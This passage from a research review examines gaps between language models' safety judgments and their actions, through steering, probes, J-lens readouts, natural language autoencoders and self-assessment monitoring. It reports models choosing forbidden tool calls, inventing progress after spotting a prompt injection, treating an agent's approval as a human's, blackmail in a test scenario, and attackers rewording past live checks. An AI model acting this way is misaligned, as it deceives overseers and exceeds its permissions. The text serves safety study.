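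They focused on actions that would work but that the policy forbids, so a model can't avoid them because they would fail. They also built matched versions that differ only in that the policy allows the action. A signal that responded only to the topic couldn't distinguish these versions. This design comes closer to the rule test than experiments with harmful requests do, although the policy facts alone determine the right answer. Sadhu and colleagues' crossed cases are stricter because they require a model to combine the rule with the case.

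Qwen3-32B correctly judged the action as blocked and still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 24B did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models prefer forbidden actions because they lose track of the policy when they start choosing. They trained a probe on activity from the judgment prompts and applied it unchanged to the action prompts. They removed words such as ALLOW and BLOCK from the scenarios and tested the probe on kinds of policy it hadn't seen. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.875 in Qwen, 0.840 in Gemma and 0.756 in Mistral. Picking the best layer inflates these scores somewhat, but they are well above chance, so information about whether the action is allowed remains available while the model chooses.

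The probe's cutoff didn't carry over as well as its ranking. In a separate check on one layer of Qwen, the probe ranked the cases perfectly but was only 50% accurate, because all the action prompts fell on the same side of the cutoff. Adjusting the cutoff raised accuracy to 97%. If a later part of the network also uses a fixed cutoff, it could make the same mistake. This might help explain why the models that Rodríguez and colleagues studied needed a stronger harm signal to refuse when tools were present, but neither study tested this explanation.

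### Two margins and one worked case

To compare control of the judgment with control of the action, Chen and colleagues needed a number for each. The judgment margin is

$$m_J = \log p(\text{ALLOW}) - \log p(\text{BLOCK}),$$

which is negative when the model favors BLOCK. For the action, let $\ell(a)$ be the average log probability per token of writing tool call $a$, let $t$ be the forbidden call, and let the sum run over the other listed calls. The action margin is

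$$m_A = \ell(t) - \log \sum_{a \neq t} e^{\ell(a)}.$$

A lower action margin means a weaker preference for the forbidden call.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to email the customer records, with invented starting values. It gives BLOCK a probability of 0.90 and ALLOW 0.10, so $m_J = \log 0.10 - \log 0.90 = -2.20$. The call that sends the file scores −0.20, asking a manager scores −0.90, and saving a draft scores −1.40. The action margin is then

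$$m_A = -0.20 - \log(e^{-0.90} + e^{-1.40}) = 0.226.$$

The assistant judges that the email is forbidden and still prefers to send it.

Chen and colleagues then built two steering directions. The judgment direction averages $-\nabla m_J$ over training scenarios, where the gradient $\nabla$ shows which small change in the residual stream raises the margin fastest. The action direction averages $-\nabla m_A$ in the same way. The researchers added each direction at the last token of the prompt, with the same strength. Applying the average effects they measured at layer 32 of Qwen to the invented case gives these results:

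| Steering | Judgment margin | Action margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.20 | 0.226 |
| Judgment direction, added to each prompt in turn | −3.08 | 0.224 |
| Action direction, added to the action prompt | – | 0.131 |

The judgment direction raises the probability of BLOCK from 90% to about 96% but lowers the action margin by only 0.002, which is 2.1% of the 0.095 drop that the action direction produces. The corresponding figure is 3.6% in Gemma, where the small effect was toward the forbidden call rather than away from it, and 1.0% in Mistral.

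Even the action direction doesn't change the choice in this example. But the action margin is a per-token average, so a change of 0.095 would add up to a substantial 1.9 over a 20-token call.

The low percentages are less surprising than they look, because the researchers built the action direction to move the same margin they use to compare the two directions, and almost any other direction would move it much less. The judgment direction may also promote the word "BLOCK" more than it changes the assessment, just as the refusal direction in the reply inversion task seemed to promote the word "No". Promoting that word would have little effect in an action prompt, where the answer is a tool call.

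Judgment steering worked about equally badly in scenarios with and without a gap. At layer 32 of Qwen, it lowered the action margin by 0.002 in the 16 scenarios with a gap and by 0.003 in the 44 without one. If the judgment controlled the action only when the model behaved well, steering should have worked better in the scenarios without a gap. So there is little sign that this judgment signal controlled the action in those scenarios either.

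### A judgment followed by an action

A fairer test puts the safety judgment before the action. Chen and colleagues used a text with a judgment line that always read BLOCK, followed by a request for the final action. They added the judgment direction just before the word BLOCK and measured the action margin later in the text. For comparison, they added either a random direction at the same point or the action direction at the later request.

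The last row of the table comes from a related experiment, in which the researchers themselves wrote ALLOW or BLOCK into the action prompt. Positive numbers mean a weaker preference for the forbidden call.

| Reduction in the action margin | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction, written BLOCK unchanged | 0.001 | −0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Random direction at the same point | −0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
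| Action direction at the later request | 0.044 | 0.212 | 0.094 |
| Written BLOCK in place of ALLOW | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.152 |

The judgment direction strongly affected the judgment, moving its margin 4 to 19 points toward BLOCK, but its effect on the later action was no different from that of a random direction. Pushing toward ALLOW didn't increase the model's preference for the forbidden call either, so the null result isn't only due to pushing an already firm judgment further toward BLOCK.

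The same models that didn't respond to a large change in the internal judgment responded clearly when the text contained the word BLOCK. The written word is also a better comparison than the action direction, because the researchers didn't tune the word to move the action margin.

Steering can create artificial states, so Chen and colleagues also ran a swap test. They swapped the residual stream just before the written judgment between two matched versions, one where the policy forbids the action and one where it allows it. With the written judgment fixed at BLOCK, the action margin barely changed in any model.

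The swap provides limited evidence because it hardly changed the judgment. The average shift in the judgment margin was at most about 0.4, and in Qwen it was indistinguishable from zero. The policy also remained in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it, so the model might assess the action again when it chooses, using activations that the swap didn't change. The experiment shows that the action depends little on the copy of the judgment at one layer and one token, but it can't rule out that another assessment controls the action.

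That would be close to the parallel arrangement described at the start, in which the policy affects the judgment and the choice separately. Here the researchers changed only one position, which gives a cleaner result but makes it easier to miss an effect spread over many tokens. The earlier test of a choice made before reasoning had the opposite problem, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote.

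### How much the two kinds of control overlap

A single average direction may miss part of the judgment. Chen and colleagues therefore collected the gradients from many scenarios and found the 16 directions that best summarized them, once for judgment and once for action. If the columns of $U_J$ and $U_A$ hold these directions, the overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{16}\,\lVert U_J^\top U_A \rVert_F^2,$$

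where the double bars with subscript $F$, once squared, add up the squares of all the entries. $S$ is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random sets in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions would overlap by about 16/5,120, or 0.31%.

The overlap was 2.50% in Qwen and 3.28% in Gemma at layer 32, and 0.87% in Mistral at layer 24. All three are above chance but small. Noise in the estimates can't explain the small overlap, because two estimates of the same set, each made from half the data, overlapped by 42% to 55%.

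The researchers next split the action direction into the part inside the judgment space and the part perpendicular to it, and steered with each at equal strength. In Qwen, the perpendicular part lowered the action margin by 0.1225 and the part inside the judgment space lowered it by 0.0110. In Mistral, the reductions were closer, at 0.0240 and 0.0113 respectively. So some of what controls the judgment can also influence the action in Mistral, but most of what controls the action is outside the judgment space.

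A larger overlap doesn't guarantee shared control of judgment and action. At layer 48 of Gemma, the overlap rose to 7.13%, but steering with the part inside the judgment space slightly increased the model's preference for the forbidden call. Action steering can also move the judgment the wrong way. Gemma's action direction makes the forbidden call less likely, but when the researchers added it on the judgment prompt, the model shifted toward ALLOW in all 60 cases.

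These results are all scores for a fixed list of possible tool calls in simulated scenarios. No agent carried out a call, and the models wrote no reasoning before they answered. A small change in a score may not change which action an agent takes, and reasoning may connect judgment to action in ways this setup leaves out. *SEAM* covers actions that agents carried out and also finds a gap between judgment and action, but it doesn't show what produced the gap inside the models.

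### When the written judgment changes

In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps moved the judgment enough to switch the answer between ALLOW and BLOCK. Chen and colleagues gave the model its new answer before asking for an action. The action margin shifted by 0.135 in the expected direction in these 10 cases, but hardly moved when the answer stayed the same. The shift is close to the 0.152 they got by writing the answer into the prompt themselves, so most of the effect probably passes through the written answer.

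Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found an even closer link between a written answer and the next action. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on 252 scenarios in which it could either cause harm to protect its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. The model first answered with a single letter, then made one tool call that either carried out the harm or declined it.

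The researchers made two copies of each conversation and inserted the letter for the harmful choice in one and the letter for refusal in the other, to separate the letter's effect from the model's own inclination. The model took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time after the harmful letter and about 3.4% of the time after the refusal letter.

Let $w$ be the probability that the model picks the harmful letter when it chooses for itself. It can reach the harmful action after either letter, so the total probability is

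$$P(\text{harmful action}) = (1-w)\times 0.034 + w \times 0.981 = 0.034 + 0.947w.$$

A formula with two constants predicts that a model that picks the harmful letter 20% of the time will take the harmful action 22% of the time. The same constants worked for nearly all the conflicts, and letting them vary with the conflict hardly improved the predictions.

### How both results can hold

Chen and colleagues changed the internal state behind a judgment but kept the written word the same, while Jaipersaud and Creager changed the written answer. Later steps take the written word as input, but the models seem to make little further use of the internal activity that produced it.

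Suppose a model writes BLOCK whenever its judgment margin is below zero. Lowering the margin from −2 to −6 makes the judgment much firmer, but the model still writes BLOCK, so its action barely changes. Raising the margin from −0.5 to 0.5 is a much smaller change, but the model now writes ALLOW and its action shifts. Mistral's 10 changed answers fit this pattern. A model that writes its judgment down first can therefore follow an assess-then-act sequence even if the strength of its internal judgment has almost no direct effect on the action.

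The inserted letter is also more than a verdict, because it records a choice to cause the harm or refuse. The tool call only has to match that choice. A written BLOCK marks an action as not allowed, but the model still has to choose what to do. That may be why Llama-3.3-70B could write an assessment of a risk in *AURA-Eval* and then act unsafely more than half the time. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how reliably an agent follows its written safety judgments.

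Jaipersaud and Creager limit their result to this tightly controlled setup. Their other experiments support that limit by showing that the required form of answer can change the model's action even when the situation stays the same. On 94 of the conflicts, set in fictional scenarios, the model's average probability of picking the harmful option by letter was 37.5%. It chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to make a tool call with no inserted choice before it.

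When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, the rate fell to 2.8%. In 84% of those runs it never reached either outcome, so the low rate is not evidence that the model judged the harm and declined.

### What models report about themselves

Developers sometimes ask a model about its general tendencies and use the answers to predict what it will do. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between such answers and behavior in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured behavior with two games, in which a model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and self-reports with two questionnaires designed for people.

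The effect of steering depended on what the researchers built the direction from. Directions built from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not clearly change behavior in any of the 40 corresponding tests with the games. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behavior in all 16 tests, but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

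Directions derived from explicit instructions to take or avoid risks seemed to affect both. But removing cues such as references to larger quantities left only 32% of the directions' effect on behavior, so much of that effect came from wording that favored high numbers.

The directions for self-report and behavior were nearly perpendicular, and Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them freely. When both pushed toward more risk or both toward less, self-reports and behavior moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

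The two still share some later processing. Removing related directions throughout the network weakened the effects much more than removing them from the steering vector alone, though part of that loss may come from disrupting the model's ability to answer with numbers at all. The questionnaire also measures a general tendency, whereas ALLOW or BLOCK is a judgment about the next tool call, so it could be more closely tied to behavior than a self-description is.

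## Reading a model's unspoken assessment of a request

A model's self-report, such as a written ALLOW or BLOCK, is a response to a question and can differ from the internal state that drives its action. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that translate a model's internal activity into words without asking the model anything. Unlike probes, these methods don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. If a model registers that a request is dangerous but doesn't say so, they could reveal this even if nobody trained a probe to detect it.

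### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that a given state of the network makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose researchers nudge the residual stream slightly at one token in layer $\ell$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each entry of a final vector moves for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. The researchers computed these tables on 1,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged them:

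$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $y_s$ is the final-layer vector at token $s$, which is either $t$ or a later token. The mean covers all such token pairs in all the samples. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the vector's readout.

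Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. In an invented example, a pattern of activity raises the score of "unsafe" by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three texts, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so the pattern counts toward "unsafe" but not "Tuesday".

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of the network's activity is the closest such sum, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in that activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model the team studied most, readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and just predict the next token in the last few.

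Words in the readout can be steps in the model's reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 prompts of this kind.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting how the model does the task. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence the researchers inserted. So finding "unsafe" in a readout doesn't show that the model's next action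 depends on it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn a model's internal activity into short descriptions, which can express a whole thought, unlike a list of words. They use two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a single activity vector in place of one word, and writes a description of the vector. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to recreate the vector.

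If $h$ is the original vector, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns to guess the vectors more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good guesses. The trained pairs explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors, which means their squared error is 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

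The descriptions can be wrong because the reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether the text is true. The reward doesn't require readable text either, so the team first trains both models on summaries and then penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the two models train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use details the verbalizer invented. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

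Descriptions can still identify something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two vectors. The steering changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Concerns that appear while the model reads

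In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the harm signal was clearest at the end of the request. The J-lens can pick up a safety concern earlier. In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is either a standard 1,000 milligrams or a dangerous 8,000. At the word "is", Sonnet 4.5's readout contains "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. Only the dose differs between the two versions, so the readout reflects the dose and not just the topic of painkillers.

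Sonnet's base model shows "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Before assistant training, the J-space mostly tracks what the model needs to predict the text, and afterward it also contains the assistant's reactions to what the user has written. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes this change as the model adopting "Claude's point of view".

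Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern on ten prompts in which a user unknowingly describes a hazard, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. But the base model gave similar replies, even though danger-related words typically reached the top of its readout only once it was answering. A model can therefore warn a user without forming the assessment early. The team didn't remove the early assessment from the trained model to see whether its reply would change.

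Another case involves a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material to manipulate a model that reads it. An automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it, then returned fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout taken within those results included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Opus didn't mention the results or its suspicion, and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. Its assessment was correct, but its reply was dishonest, so recognizing an attack doesn't ensure a good response. This is a single transcript, and the researchers didn't test whether the suspicion caused the omission.

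In a third test, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 act against its preferences. They asked it to choose between two outcomes, neither obviously right, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, and started its reply with the option it had ranked lower. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the inserted choice matched the model's preference or was a factual mistake.

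Sonnet's unspoken objection rarely affected what it wrote next. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had ranked lower, and in most of the rest it ended its reply, so it almost never corrected itself. It can do so, though. When the researchers inserted a factual error or an obviously wrong answer about someone else's preferences, Sonnet argued for the error only 3% of the time.

One case from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 comes closer to a policy check than a preference does. The model had another agent approve an action for it, then used the approval as if it had come from a person. The readout showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model composed the message and "unsafe" as it took the action. This looks like a judgment-action gap in which the model never writes its judgment in the text.

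### Changing the unspoken assessment

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such an assessment affects what a model does by changing it in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognized a staged test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, but in 13 when the researchers ablated the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

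An assessment in the J-space helped prevent the blackmail, but that assessment was "this isn't real" rather than "this is wrong". In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

In their other experiment, the researchers used training to add an assessment. Counterfactual reflection training teaches a model what it would say if it were interrupted and asked to reflect. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, stopped it at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

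The researchers gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Haiku then wrote a reflection of a few paragraphs, applying the relevant principles to the task. In one example, an agent had silenced a failing test by replacing a function with a line that does nothing useful, and Haiku called this deceptive. The researchers then deleted the principles from the prompts and trained Haiku to produce the reflections without them.

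Deliberative alignment also deletes the written rules before training, but it trains the model on its reasoning and its answer to the request. Reflection training trains the model only on the text that follows the interruption. For the customer-records assistant, this would mean stopping it before it sends the email, asking which principles apply, and training it only on its reply. If its behavior also improves in use, when nobody interrupts it, the training must have changed something it does without writing it out.

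They tested Haiku on two kinds of dishonesty. In 27 long transcripts, an agent fails to find a software bug and plants one itself, and the model must then summarize its progress. In 100 shorter role-plays, the instructions contain a hidden aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees, and a user asks an innocent question. A language model graded the replies from 0 for full honesty to 1 for outright deception.

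After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before Haiku replied. The researchers then ablated the directions for the ethics and reflection words that had increased most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Average dishonesty | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, ethics words ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |
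| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden aim, ethics words ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, ablation removes nearly all of the improvement, shrinking the difference between the untrained and trained models from 0.18 to 0.03. On the hidden aims, about three quarters of the improvement remains, with a difference of 0.25 when both models are ablated, compared with 0.33 originally. The trained model's score alone suggests a larger effect, because it rises from 0.05 to 0.23, more than half of the original difference, but ablation also makes the untrained model more deceptive. The researchers suggest that the remaining improvement depends on concepts outside their word list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

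The ablation might instead have made an honest confession harder to write without affecting any assessment, because each J-lens direction makes the model more likely to write a certain word, and the ablation removed the directions for "honestly" and "truth". The untrained model's steady 0.25 on the planted bugs is only weak evidence against this, because these words were less active there and the ablation had less to remove. Ablating an equal number of unrelated words that training had also strengthened would be a useful comparison.

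Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an unspoken assessment can drive behavior. The researchers never trained the replies they tested, and the improvement on the planted bugs depended on concepts that Haiku hadn't written down. But they added a general concern for honesty, not a verdict on whether a particular rule allows an action. The experiment also never reversed a principle, so it doesn't address the rule test.

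### Concern without refusal in a medical study

An unspoken concern can also be present when the model complies. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) applied a natural language autoencoder to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They gave it 20 unsafe medical requests, such as to fabricate trial data or withhold information from patients, and 20 harmless medical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other 6.

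The verbalizer described the activity at every token of the request and the reply. Another language model, which never saw the request, labeled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal. The table shows for how many requests each label appeared at least once.

| | Refused (14) | Complied (6) | Harmless (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern while reading | 11 | 6 | 0 |
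| Refusal while reading | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal while answering | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The concern separated unsafe requests from harmless ones, but it didn't predict refusal. It appeared for all six requests that Gemma complied with and was missing for three that it refused. The later reply can't have influenced these descriptions, because information in the network only flows forward. Hauke and colleagues conclude that recognizing a request as unsafe and deciding to refuse it are separate events.

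They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the commitment to refuse seems to form only during generation. While the model was still reading the requests, refusal was already detectable in 5 of the 14 it went on to refuse and in none of the 6 others. That difference isn't statistically significant, but with groups this small, an early sign of the decision could easily be missed. The result for the replies was almost inevitable, since a description of the model's activity midway through writing a refusal will probably mention refusing.

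The conclusion is also limited because Gemma always generated the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether it would refuse. By the top layer of the last prompt token, Gemma had already computed the first word of its reply. The verbalizer only described layer 41 of 62, so it would miss a decision that forms in later layers. It is therefore safer to say that the decision was not yet readable at layer 41 than that Gemma had not yet made it.

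The safety concern may reflect little more than the subject of the request. The unsafe requests were blatant, and someone reading only their text could probably have sorted them from the harmless ones. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a monitor based on the signal might flag too much sensitive but legitimate medical material. They also note that the verbalizer may draw on its own knowledge rather than on information in the vector. Because they changed nothing inside Gemma, the study can't show whether the concern contributed to the 14 refusals.

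The study mainly looked at prompt injections. In one version, text hidden in a patient's discharge letter told Gemma to write a cheerful summary and leave out the diagnoses. The judge detected the manipulation in 49 of 50 cases when it read descriptions of Gemma's internal activity, but in only 2 of 50 when it read the summaries. The descriptions included phrases such as "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". They show that Gemma represented what it was doing, which is different from Opus 4.5 representing the search results as fake. An agent can represent an instruction it is following without having judged whether it should follow it.

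The method also missed most cases of one of the most effective attacks. When the hidden text imitated a system instruction to favor a certain blood-pressure drug, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases. The judge detected the manipulation from the internal descriptions in only 7 of them.

### How much of an assessment the words capture

The lens examples that concern safety also rest on few prompts, and the researchers chose the words to look for in each set. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly the lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation", and compared the scores with places where an autoencoder's output described the model as suspecting a test. These places scored higher than others 85% of the time. This agreement between the two methods makes readouts of test awareness somewhat more credible, but nobody has made the same comparison for safety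 concerns.

The J-lens can also only name concepts that are a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Nor does it show how concepts relate. For the customer-records email, a readout of "customer", "outside" and "allowed" would fit either a model that has judged the email acceptable or one that has just read a rule about what is allowed. This is a serious problem for studying policy checks, because a policy check depends on how a rule applies to a case.

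The researchers have two partial remedies. The first builds directions for about 12,700 common words, including words that span several tokens, from passages in which each word would come next. This method reads "blackmail" correctly. The second trains a model to propose short phrases, and on the overdose example it produced "this dosage be toxic". The phrases explain only 31% of the variation in the activity, so they too leave out most of what the network represents.

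The J-space had most of the effect on the model's answers in a swapping experiment, which counters the related objection that it is too small a part of the network to matter. When the team isolated the activity for a concept such as a sport or a country, the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variation. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

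That test favors the J-space, because the model's task was to name the concept, and the lens picks out directions that lead to naming. Questions with a hidden step, like the one about the spider, are a fairer test. On those questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the second swap from altering the J-space indirectly.

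These results concern facts and reasoning, and refusal may work differently. The team also removed the most active J-space content while the model performed 14 kinds of task, none of which tested refusal. Classification and simple recall barely got worse, but multi-step reasoning nearly collapsed. Models get extensive practice at refusing, so an obvious refusal might bypass the J-space, as detecting a stray French sentence did. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar warning about harmful behavior that training has made automatic. An empty readout therefore doesn't prove that the model made no assessment.

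Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialized processes at once. They called the finding a landmark, but questioned whether the J-space has as narrow a capacity as the human workspace, because the J-space can hold about 25 active words.

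Anthropic's team responded with new experiments. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it had to hold a concept in mind and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence, the concept and the arithmetic rarely appeared at the same token. If safety concerns behave the same way, a demanding task could push one out of the readout for a few tokens, and a monitor that checked only those tokens would miss it.

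Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raised an objection that matters more for policy checks. They accept that some representations in these models are unusually available for reporting and reasoning, but are less sure that these form one connected system. The lens selects directions that influence later words, and each direction could do so through a separate mechanism. In a connected system, a single "unsafe" representation could affect the refusal, the choice of tool and the explanation to the user. If the mechanisms are separate, "unsafe" could be available for an explanation without stopping the tool call.

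The best evidence for a connected system comes from using the same swap on different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers worked in none of 48. The researchers didn't try this with a safety concern. A direct test would be to replace "unsafe" with "safe" in the overdose example and check whether the model's warning and its advice both change.

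## Designing assistants that check themselves

A developer can't assume that a model's own assessment will stop a forbidden action. The developer can still get an assessment from the model's words, a second model or the network's internal activity, and decide what it should trigger. These designs rest on different assumptions about how the model works, and they handle the customer-records email differently.

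### Assessing the conversation after the reply

The least demanding design lets the model reply and then asks it about the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a short report stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The user never sees this report, and it doesn't enter the later conversation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

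Self-assessment takes little extra computation because it reuses work the model has already done. For each token, a transformer's attention heads compute keys and values that later tokens use, and the system stores these in the KV cache. Once Claude has replied, the whole conversation is in the cache, so the assessment requires only processing the new instruction and generating a few tokens. A separate safety model has to process the conversation and a long set of safety rules from the beginning. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds under 2% to computation, while some separate classifiers add nearly 25%.

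According to the same article, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude only on these assessments, not on the users' messages or Claude's replies, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, identifying the right harm category, correctly reporting whether it had refused, and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's.

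On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Across four model sizes, the share flagged rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Claude also seems to apply a general idea of harm, because when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, it still flagged the missing category almost as often.

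These figures measure agreement with another model, so a harm that both models overlook doesn't count as an error.

The design requires only that a model can recognize a violation when asked about it, so it can work even if the model's judgment doesn't control its actions. Checking after the reply also helps because the model can use the reply in its assessment. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognized one disguised request only after writing part of the answer.

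In the customer records example, the assessment comes too late to stop the email, which has already gone out. If the instruction asked about the company's rule as well as Anthropic's, the assessment could still alert someone that the records had left the company.

凤凰网 reports that running the same check as a live block lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers learn which wording triggered the block and try another. If each new wording had a 22% chance of getting past the check, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 71% of the time. A live check might do better against ordinary mistakes, since people like the employee with the spreadsheet aren't probing the system.

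Anthropic instead collects the flags silently, groups them by customer every night, and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. Grouping also makes a 1% false-positive rate manageable. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only 7% of flags would be right. But an account with 100 harmful conversations would collect about 78 flags, compared with about one for an account with 100 harmless conversations.

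This monitoring has found abuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. It has also recorded agents based on Claude taking actions that their users hadn't authorized, which is closer to the customer-records case.

### Judging each action before it runs

A verifier judges a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Tang and colleagues, who found that agents identify risks far more often than they avoid them, built their verifier from the same model as the agent. Their design assumes that the model judges actions well but doesn't act on its judgment, so they ask for the judgment separately and give it to the agent as a written critique. The agent then proposes a new action, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts a proposal or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

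They also added an abstractor, which rewrites the record of the agent's work as a general description, because models had judged general descriptions more reliably than full records. In one case, an agent was about to share financial data. Without the abstractor, the verifier objected to details such as the date range. With it, the verifier objected that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

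The table shows how often agents avoided the risk completely. The last row is calculated from the published figures for eight models.

| | No safeguard | Safety guidelines in the prompt | Verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 27% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |
| Average | 14% | 45% | 69% |

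Most of the gain came from a single round of critique. But every test case contained a risk, so the results don't show how often the verifier would object to a harmless action. Helpfulness scores stayed close to those with safety guidelines, which is some evidence that the agents weren't just giving up.

For the customer records, the abstractor might write "the agent is about to send personal data to an outside company without approval", and the verifier would probably flag the action. But an abstractor can also omit the detail the rule depends on. If the company allows approved suppliers to receive the file, a description that mentions only "an outside company" would lead to the wrong verdict.

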